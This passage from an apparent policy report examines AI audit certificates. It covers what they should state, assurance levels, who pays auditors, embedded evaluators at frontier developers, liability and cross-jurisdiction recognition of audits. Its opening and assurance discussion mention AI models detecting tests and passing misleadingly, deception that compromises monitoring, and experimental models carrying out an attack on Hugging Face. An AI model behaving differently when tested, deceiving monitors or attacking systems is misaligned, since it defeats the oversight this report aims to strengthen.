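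The problem may be harder to solve for AI than for diesel cars. The cars could detect a test only because engineers had programmed them to, and investigators could look for the code. AI models can detect a test without anyone having intended it, so a developer can submit a model in good faith and still get a misleading pass. This strengthens the case for measuring how AI systems behave in use, as the Dresden review recommends for cars.

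## What a certificate should state and who should issue it

PIP's patients would have been harder to mislead if the CE mark on their implants had come with the sentence "We approved the factory's procedures and did not examine the implants." An auditor can't control how other people use a certificate, but can word it to contradict the most likely misreadings.

### Ten things to write down

| What the auditor should state | Misreading it would block |
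|---|---|
| Exact system and version | The audit of HiredScore's tool also covers Workday's other screening features |
| Use and population tested | A ratio from ten customers' pooled applicants describes one employer's applicants |
| Criteria and thresholds | "Passed" means the tool met a legal limit, although Local Law 144 sets none |
| Source of the data, and how much is missing | The ratio holds for applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded |
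| Conditions assumed | A result for one agent holds for a team of agents |
| Grounds for the conclusion | A model that is safe because it is weak will have safe successors |
| Matters not tested | A tool that treats men and women alike treats older applicants fairly too |
| Laws not addressed | A New York audit is a defense in a British tribunal |
| Expiry date | A two-year-old report describes today's software |
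| Events that void it | The result survives a new version, cutoff or use |

An auditor cannot list everything that was not tested, so the auditor has to choose the omissions that a reader is most likely to overlook. For companies that build frontier models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful checklist of what it calls abstraction errors, in which someone takes a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. An auditor may examine the best-behaved product while a riskier internal model runs with wider permissions. The company may later relax a filter or connect a new tool without changing the model itself. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. The public product may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are stored on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could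 run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

Deciding when a certificate should expire is difficult if the software changes every week. Brundage and colleagues propose "live" certificates, which lapse or drop to a lower grade when an important assumption stops being true, but they acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger this. If every update voided the certificate, a vendor that updated weekly would need 52 audits a year. It would be cheaper to rerun the main tests automatically after each update and bring the auditor back only if the results moved by more than a stated amount.

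### Two model statements

For a hiring tool, an auditor could write:

> On 1 October 2026 we completed an audit of CandidateRank 3.2, using the records of all 4,000 people who applied to Example Bank for teller jobs in New York City from January to June. The bank chose and paid us, supplied the records, and says it interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. Local Law 144 requires a test at the median score, where the lowest impact ratio for any group was 0.91. At the bank's cutoff of 70, the lowest was 0.84, for Black women. Our threshold was 0.8, a federal rule of thumb; the city sets none. These ratios exclude 400 applicants whose sex or race is unknown. If those applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the rest, and the tool rejected every Black woman among them while other groups' rates stayed the same, the ratio at the cutoff would be about 0.76. We did not test for age or disability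 bias, test whether scores predict good work, or assess compliance with federal, state or foreign discrimination law. This audit expires on 30 September 2027, or earlier if the version, cutoff or type of job changes.

For a frontier model:

> From 3 to 28 August 2026 we tested whether Model X, in the version dated 1 August, could break into a well-defended network without human help. The developer uses this ability as its threshold for adding safeguards. One agent, without internet access and with the misuse classifiers off, attempted 300 simulated networks once each and broke into none. This result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1% on such networks. We conclude that the model lacked the ability. We have no evidence of how the model would behave if it had the ability. The developer says this is the version it sells, but we did not verify that. We did not test teams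 of agents, biological or chemical risks, manipulation, loss of control or internal use. We did not assess compliance with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act. At the developer's request we removed the results for each type of network, which readers would need to check our conclusion. This statement expires on 30 November 2026, or earlier if the developer changes the model, gives it new tools or internet access, or learns of a serious incident. We took no payment for this work.

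Many readers won't finish either statement. This is a serious objection, because a vendor can protect itself with a disclaimer that it knows few people will read. The best answer is to include the main gap in the result itself. "Lowest ratio by sex and race 0.84; age not tested" is longer than "passed" but still short, and a vendor could hardly quote half of it without someone noticing. The full statement would serve lawyers and corporate buyers, who have reason to read it.

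Nobody appears to have tested whether either version would reduce misreading. Researchers could do so cheaply by showing one group of hiring managers the word "passed" and another the longer line, then asking both whether the tool had been tested for age bias. With 300 people in each group, they could reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points.

### Proposals for better audits behind the certificate

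A clear statement is of little use if nobody can find it. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding New York's audits and extracting their results, and they made ten recommendations based on the obstacles they met. They want laws to require a central repository, the preservation of old audits and a standard, accessible format. With a repository, anyone could see that two employers had posted the same figures. If employers also had to deposit every finished audit, they could not withhold the unfavorable ones. There is strong evidence that these problems exist, but New York has not tried the remedies. The researchers fit all 116 audits into one data structure, so a common format is at least workable.

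Jin and colleagues, who found that DNA laboratories could satisfy a vague standard with thin testing, focus on how standards are written. They recommend that a standard state the outcome wanted at each stage of an audit, then who must do what, the minimum activities and the steps in between. For example, an auditor could satisfy a rule to "address missing data" with a footnote. A rule to report how many applicants are of unknown race, and to recalculate every ratio as if the tool had rejected them, would leave much less room for such a minimal response. Jin and colleagues also want people other than the standard's intended users to help write it, since the users will tend to ask for flexibility. For DNA software, defense lawyers would be obvious candidates. Their five audit reports support the finding that a vague standard permits thin testing, but Jin and colleagues did not test a rewritten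 standard.

Auditors given a list of minimum activities may do those and stop. Brundage and colleagues would therefore fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change as models do. This approach suits audits of frontier models, where testers are still inventing methods, better than it suits hiring audits, where auditors' freedom to choose the sample has already caused problems.

Among these proposals, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* has the most practical experience behind it, because its developers used it for real audits under Local Law 144. It calls for public criteria, accredited auditors and at least partial publication of the results. The auditor may test the system directly or check tests that the company ran. The second method is more efficient for a large company with its own audit team, but it also makes rubber-stamping easier, so a certificate should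 state which method the auditor used. The New York audits show that the framework is usable, but not that employers or applicants drew sounder conclusions from the reports.

Britain has treated the problem as a shortage of good auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, of which independent firms were a relatively small part. It said the market was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024 and could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI were reduced. The government, which left office in 2026, planned a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for auditors and an £11 million innovation fund. More trained auditors would help, but the market could also grow by selling easy passes, and a voluntary code does little to stop that.

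### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can write the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. To make the difference visible, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Typical work | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of testing through an API, with some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
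| 2, moderate | Months of work with deeper access to systems, training logs and staff | $1 million or more | Faults outside the samples examined, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years of monitoring with full access | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with hardware verification and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

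They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the upper two levels not yet feasible and described their cost estimates as very uncertain. Some contributors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit from more demand for them.

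The main advantage of the levels is that each comes with a description of what an audit at that level cannot detect. "We found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" is a fair conclusion at level 1, but at that level the auditor has largely taken the company's word for what the system is. Customers may mistake the level for a safety grade. It measures how confident the auditor is, so an auditor could in principle find at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. The level should therefore always appear with the auditor's conclusion.

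The levels are still a proposal, but a METR review from October 2026 illustrates why something like them would be useful. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states at the top that the reviewers relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". Since they did no testing of their own, the review would not reach level 1.

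### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most of the regimes discussed so far, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues write that payment should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for repeat business. Auditors of other industries often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to independence. An AI auditor that earned its income equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from each, exceeding both limits.

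The best evidence on who should issue a certificate comes from pollution audits. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

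The experiment changed payment, assignment and rechecking together, so it can't show which mattered most. Rechecking a chimney is also easier than rechecking a frontier model. But the experiment did test, against a comparison group, a reform that AI regulators could copy. New York could assign bias auditors from a list and charge employers a standard fee, and Local Law 144 audits are simple enough for a second auditor to repeat.

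Frontier developers have instead invited in nonprofits that take no fee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's only payment for its work at Anthropic was free use of the models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

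An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company's goodwill. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR itself discloses that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". A financial auditor with comparable ties might have to step aside. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic, but it doesn't follow that METR's findings are worthless, since METR has publicly called an Anthropic report inadequate.

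After the Enron scandal, Congress created an oversight board to set standards for financial auditors, inspect their audits and punish bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Its job would be harder until AI auditors agree on what good work looks like.

### Access and the right to publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and use of internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require some redactions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

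The new terms led to more redaction, since an evaluator who sees more confidential information has more to leave out. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review that Jurkovic and colleagues wrote under older terms, but did neither. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on about fifteen staff interviews and eleven weeks of work at the company. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

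METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. That keeps a company from hiding that material is missing, although readers still can't check the material itself. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

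In September, Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access to OpenAI. The pilot that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their tasks differ, and Goodfire's is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside models during training. Mowshowitz (2026) compares this to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

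Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception. It takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

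The ban on publishing results about internal models is a large gap, because experimental models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the attack. Apollo's pilot, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), does cover internal use, with a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months.

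Apollo faces a different restriction. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for two days, Apollo would need the system's logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. The rule protects OpenAI from rumor but also gives it some influence over whether awkward facts are published. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

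Secrecy is a legitimate concern because a detailed account of a safeguard's weaknesses could help an attacker, and test questions about biological weapons can themselves be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The OpenAI pilots had not produced reports by early December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how their publication terms work in practice.

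Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a deeper objection to relying on private access. She argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for auditing, because companies do not make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify and researchers have no settled methods for testing them. If so, asking a trusted evaluator for a verdict replaces the company's opaque judgment with the evaluator's, while publishing the evidence would help researchers develop real standards. This is a good reason to call the current reports assessments rather than certificates. The objection applies much less to hiring, where anyone with the records can recalculate an impact ratio.

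### Liability for misleading statements

The French judgments against TÜV Rheinland show that a court can make a certifier pay for negligence, though the victims waited more than a decade. A stricter rule would make auditors liable for any harm from a system they had passed, even if they had not been careless. That could leave nobody willing to audit frontier models.

Suppose an auditor charges $450,000 and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss. Under strict liability for the whole loss, the auditor's expected cost is $1 million, more than twice the fee. If the auditor is liable only for negligence, and is negligent in 5% of such cases, the expected cost falls to $50,000. A small nonprofit might still refuse the audit, since a single judgment could bankrupt it. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny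 is most valuable.

They propose a limited safe harbour, a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. It would also protect outside researchers from losing their accounts for testing a model's safety. Their main condition is that the developer, the auditor or both must remain liable for harm within the audit's scope. They are also wary of shielding developers in exchange for shallow audits. Nobody has yet measured how liability affects the supply or honesty of AI auditors.

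A detailed certificate would make negligence easier to judge. If an auditor states that nobody tested for age bias, an older applicant has little reason to blame the auditor for missing it. If the auditor writes that a tool is "fair and unbiased", a court could reasonably ask what tests supported the claim. The vendor should likewise answer for its own advertising. If it turns "lowest ratio by sex and race 0.84; age not tested" into "independently certified as fair", it has made a new claim, and the auditor should not be liable for it.

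## Rules for accepting another regime's audit

Someone who reads a well-worded certificate knows what the auditor tested, but still has to decide how much the audit counts under different rules. Legislators can settle that in advance in several ways, which differ in how much the accepting side still checks for itself, and so in who suffers if the two sets of rules match badly. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

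| Device | Effect of a result from another regime | AI example | Who bears the risk of a poor match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to be weighed | Whatever weight a judge or regulator gives it | Following a federal framework as a sign of reasonable care | The company, which may fail to persuade |
| Crosswalk | None in law; it shows which clauses may overlap | Tables matching American guidance to ISO/IEC 42001 | Whoever relies on the table |
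| Safe harbour or affirmative defence | Protection from some liability, if the company proves it met the conditions | Colorado's 2024 Act | People harmed, once the company has proved its defence |
| Rebuttable presumption | Compliance, unless someone shows otherwise | Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act | The authority that must find contrary evidence, and the public until it does |
| Equivalence | Compliance with the other rule counts as compliance with this one | Federal incident reports under California's SB 53 | The public in the accepting state |
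| Mutual recognition | Each side accepts assessments by the other's bodies | Foreign assessment bodies under the EU AI Act | People where the product is used, whose own regulator has not checked it |

The order is only rough. For example, a company that proves an affirmative defence wins its case, but a regulator can still overturn a presumption.

### What a matched clause proves

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing risks from AI. NIST does not certify anyone against it, so a company that claims to follow the framework is usually relying on its own judgment. A court can treat that claim as evidence of care and ask what the company did. This protects the public well but gives vendors little certainty before they sell a product.

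NIST has published a crosswalk between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and has worked with Singapore and Japan on crosswalks to their national guidance. A company can use these tables to find documents it already has, but they are much less reliable as proof of compliance.

For example, NIST's framework calls for organizations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. A crosswalk could reasonably put this in one row with ISO/IEC 42001's impact assessment and the EU AI Act's search for bias in data, but the row would establish only that the clauses share a subject. A vendor that had compared men with women could file that comparison under each clause, and the row would not show that European law also covers age, or whether anyone outside the company had checked the work.

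The direction of a match also matters. NIST's method for comparing standards distinguishes clauses that are equal, clauses where one contains the other, and clauses that only overlap. Suppose a company has passed an audit under standard A, and a crosswalk matches 45 of the 50 clauses in standard B to clauses in A. If only 20 of those clauses in A are at least as strict as their counterparts in B, the pass carries over for 40% of B, even though a consultant might report 90% coverage. The five unmatched clauses could also include the one on age.

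### Colorado's repealed defence

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. The law gave companies two kinds of protection.

If an employer met its duties under the Act, the state's Attorney General had to presume, subject to rebuttal, that it had used reasonable care. Those duties included having a risk-management program that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework.

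The other was an affirmative defence for companies that had already broken the law. A company had to find the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and fix it. Apart from that violation, it had to comply with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, another recognized framework at least as strict as the Act, or one the Attorney General had designated. The company had to prove all this, and it could use the defence only against the Attorney General. A rejected applicant could still sue under other discrimination laws.

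Holding a certificate was therefore not enough for the defence. A company that never noticed its tool was rejecting older applicants could not have cured the violation, so it could not have used the defence. The presumption was riskier for applicants because a company could have run a reasonable program and still missed the bias. To show a lack of care, the Attorney General would have needed evidence from inside the company.

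Both provisions also referred to the "latest version" of NIST's framework, so a federal agency could have changed the conditions of a Colorado defence without a vote in Colorado. Such a change was a realistic prospect, because in July 2025 the White House recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

Legislators repealed the Act before it took effect, so nobody knows how well these protections would have worked. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the AI company x.AI had sued to block the Act, and the Attorney General had agreed to pause enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

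The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no defence for companies that follow a framework. Instead, companies generally get 60 days to cure a violation after the Attorney General notifies them, if a cure is possible. The law also states that complying with it is no defence to breaking any other law. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, Goodwin expects companies to keep using governance frameworks anyway to show that they took reasonable care. NIST's framework would then count as ordinary evidence, with no guaranteed effect.

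### Texas's narrower use of NIST

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, gives less protection for following NIST than the safe harbour lawyers sometimes describe. The Act bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing (including adversarial testing), following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only a defendant that relies on internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to NIST's main framework, or with another recognized framework. Following NIST does not protect a defendant under this clause unless it also discovers the violation.

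The Generative AI Profile is an odd choice for hiring because NIST wrote it for systems that produce content such as text and images. A vendor whose tool only scores applicants may need a different framework. Texas's defence also does not expressly require the company to fix what it found, which Colorado's did. However, a separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation before the Attorney General can sue. Texans cannot sue under the Act themselves, so if the defence protects a company that deserved a penalty, nobody else can seek one under the same law.

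### Equivalent rules and incident reports

Texas treats a federally insured bank as complying with its ban on AI discrimination if the bank obeys all banking laws, even if those laws don't deal with the same harm. Colorado's 2024 Act accepted banking rules only if they were substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. At a minimum, they had to require the bank to audit its AI systems regularly for illegal discrimination and reduce any it found. Colorado's version would have been harder to apply, but it at least required comparing the two regimes.

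California's SB 53 uses a similar comparison for one duty, the reporting of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule. California treats the developer as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops being equivalent.

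This design is careful because it covers only what the two rules share. A developer that files a federal incident report would still have to publish and follow its safety framework. But the federal rule need not require reports to California, so the state could fail to learn of incidents. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York avoids this problem by requiring developers who use the federal route to send the state copies of their reports at the same time.

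Equivalence also depends on which state's rule is used for comparison. A federal rule that gave developers ten days to report would be stricter than California's usual 15 days but much looser than New York's 72 hours. A 48-hour deadline would be stricter than both, but if the rule covered only incidents that killed someone, it would miss incidents that both states require developers to report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with incident-reporting rules, so one federal report may have to qualify as equivalent in three states.

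States have less scope to accept one another's audits of frontier developers, because their laws require so few. New York's original RAISE Act called for an annual independent compliance audit, but legislators dropped it in the amended version. California may add requirements. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. If California adopts such standards, it will have to decide again which outside assessments to accept.

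### Foreign assessment bodies under the AI Act

Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows assessment bodies outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies on two conditions. The EU must have an agreement with their country, and the bodies must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

Foreign bodies approved under Article 39 would apply the AI Act, not their own country's law. An American laboratory could one day assess a biometric system for sale in Europe, but a New York bias audit would not count as a European assessment even if an approved American firm performed it. Article 39 does not affect most hiring tools, because vendors, wherever they are based, assess those tools themselves.

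Recognition is safer if both countries first adopt the same rules. CEPS's *Artificial intelligence conformity assessment in Ukraine* (2026) describes the Act's conformity assessment as a condition of Ukraine's accession to the EU and of the Ukraine Facility, an EU funding program. If Ukraine adopts the same requirements, the remaining risk is that its assessors apply them less well than EU assessors do. That risk is serious, as the failures of aviation regulators showed, but regulators can investigate it by inspecting the assessors.

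### Answering three standards with one submission

Software can already do some of the comparison between regimes. *AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks one set of evidence against several standards. The program encodes 26 requirements from four sources on cybersecurity and privacy: the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme and the EU's data-protection law. None of these is an AI standard, but reusing evidence across them raises the same problem as reusing an AI audit.

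In the main example, a simulated energy company submits its access policy, a report on multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides a password) and a sample of its access logs. The program checks that the company has approved the policy, switched on multi-factor authentication and applied it to at least 90% of accounts. The company reports 95%, so the program finds it compliant. It then records that finding once for each of three standards, with the relevant clause attached.

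The program reuses specific facts, such as the 95%, and makes a new finding for each standard, so it can also detect a shortfall. When the company reports encrypting 85% of its data and the rule requires 95%, the program identifies the missing coverage and the clause that requires it. An auditor who knew only that the company had passed an earlier assessment could not do this.

The shared 95% threshold is too low for Cyber Essentials, which requires multi-factor authentication for all users of cloud services that offer it. If any of the 5% of accounts without it belong to such users, the company would fail Cyber Essentials even though the program reports that it complies.

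Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues compared seven of their mappings with NIST's published references. Four matched exactly, and the other three pointed to different controls in the same family. They do not count those three as errors, but an auditor would still need to check whether the neighboring controls call for the same evidence. They also found that the program accepts facts that a company declares without proof. If the declared 95% is false, all three findings that rely on it are unsupported.

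The main test had only 11 evaluations, and the same author wrote the rules, the evidence and the correct answers. The study shows that automated reuse is feasible if someone defines each requirement precisely, records the source of every fact and verifies the facts, but not that it is feasible for a vague requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy.

### Reuse the evidence and test the gap

A sensible rule for partial acceptance is to reuse the evidence but not the verdict, and to test only what the evidence leaves open. Suppose a British employer is considering a tool with a New York bias audit. It could proceed as follows:

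1. Obtain the data behind the published ratios, and confirm that the auditor tested the version now on sale.
2. Recalculate the selection rates at its own cutoff.
3. List what British law makes relevant but the data do not cover, such as age, disability and whether scores predict good work.
4. Commission tests of those points on suitable applicants, and reach its own conclusion.

Colorado's new law applies much the same rule to loans. A lender that sends a rejected customer the notice required by federal credit law does not need to send a separate Colorado notice, provided the federal one "also satisfies" Colorado's requirements. The lender can add a short statement to the same letter saying that an automated system influenced the decision and explaining how to get more information.

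The value of a gap test is easy to calculate. In the earlier Bayesian example, 900 systems passed audit A, and 475 of them (53%) complied with standard B. Suppose a further test passes 90% of compliant systems and 20% of non-compliant ones:

compliant systems that pass = 475 × 0.9 ≈ 428

non-compliant systems that pass = 425 × 0.2 = 85

probability of compliance after both passes = 428 ÷ (428 + 85) ≈ 83%

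Nearly all of this assurance comes from the gap test. If the regulator had ignored audit A's verdict and started from 50%, a pass on the gap test would have raised the probability to 82%. Audit A is still worth having because its records can make the gap test cheaper.

The 83% is correct only if the two tests err independently, meaning that a non-compliant system that passed the first test is no more likely than any other non-compliant system to pass the second. If the second test passed 60% of the non-compliant systems that had passed the first, the probability of compliance would be only 63%. Reusing evidence makes shared errors more likely, so the second tester should check a sample of the old records against their source and collect some new data.

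### The cost of duplicate audits

Companies have a fair complaint about repeated audits. At the earlier example's prices of €60,000 for applicant records and €20,000 for each analysis, a vendor that ran a full audit in each of five jurisdictions would spend €400,000. That is 40% of annual sales for a vendor that sells €1 million a year, but 0.04% for one that sells €1 billion. One full audit followed by four gap tests on the same records would cost €160,000, which would still be a heavy burden for the small vendor. Gap tests that needed new data would cost more.

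Legislators have tried to ease this burden. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, says the EU's May agreement on simplifying the AI Act aims partly to remove double regulation. The Act also requires lower fees for small companies that need a notified body. Colorado's repealed Act excused some employers with fewer than 50 staff from doing their own impact assessment if, among other conditions, they published one from the vendor. That would have saved money, but a vendor's assessment might not have covered the employer's own applicants.

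Whether a saving is worthwhile depends on the cost of error. The next table compares three rules for the 900 systems that passed audit A. The assumptions are that a gap test costs €20,000, and that a full repeat costs €80,000 and passes 95% of compliant systems and 10% of non-compliant ones.

| Rule | Cost of testing | Non-compliant systems accepted | Compliant systems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
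| Accept the foreign pass | €0 | 425 | 0 |
| Test the gap | €18 million | 85 | About 48 |
| Repeat the audit in full | €72 million | About 43 | About 24 |

Leaving aside the cost of wrongly rejecting good systems, gap testing is worth its €18 million price if the 340 non-compliant systems it keeps out would do more than about €53,000 of harm each, on average. A full repeat is worth the extra €54 million only if the average harm exceeds about €1.3 million. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept gap tests for a small employer's hiring software but insist on a full repeat for a frontier model that might help someone attack a power grid.

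Vendors pay for the tests, but applicants suffer much of the harm when a regulator accepts a bad tool. Vendors will therefore tend to overestimate how much duplicate testing is wasteful. It would be fairer to help small vendors with subsidized tests or shared test data than to let them sell tools with more bias.

### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Wider acceptance also gives companies more certifiers to choose from. Competition can lower prices and shorten waits, which small vendors need, but it can also reward certifiers that are easy to satisfy.

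Suppose a regulator accepts audits from five certifiers. All of them pass 90% of compliant systems. Four pass 20% of non-compliant systems, and the fifth passes 85%. If 500 compliant and 500 non-compliant systems were spread evenly among the certifiers, 73% of those that passed would be compliant. But if every vendor with a non-compliant system chose the fifth certifier, the strictness of the other four would help the regulator very little, and the figure would fall to 51%.

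TRUSTe's seal is one precedent, and medical device certification is another. In 2012, reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with the flaws of a recalled design, and found a European certifier willing to approve it. An undercover investigation cannot show how common such leniency was, but a manufacturer needed only one certifier's approval to sell throughout the EU.

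The EU AI Act offers some protection against companies shopping for a favourable audit. A company that applies to a notified body must declare that it has not made the same application to another, and notified bodies must tell one another about approvals they refuse. These rules do not cover hiring tools that vendors assess themselves, or private audits that a vendor can commission and discard.

Regulators that accept foreign passes could apply the same idea more widely by requiring vendors to disclose every audit they began, including those they abandoned. They could also retest a random sample of each certifier's passes and stop accepting certifiers whose results the retests do not confirm. They would need the legal power to drop one certifier without ending the whole agreement, and enough staff to notice when a certifier should be dropped.
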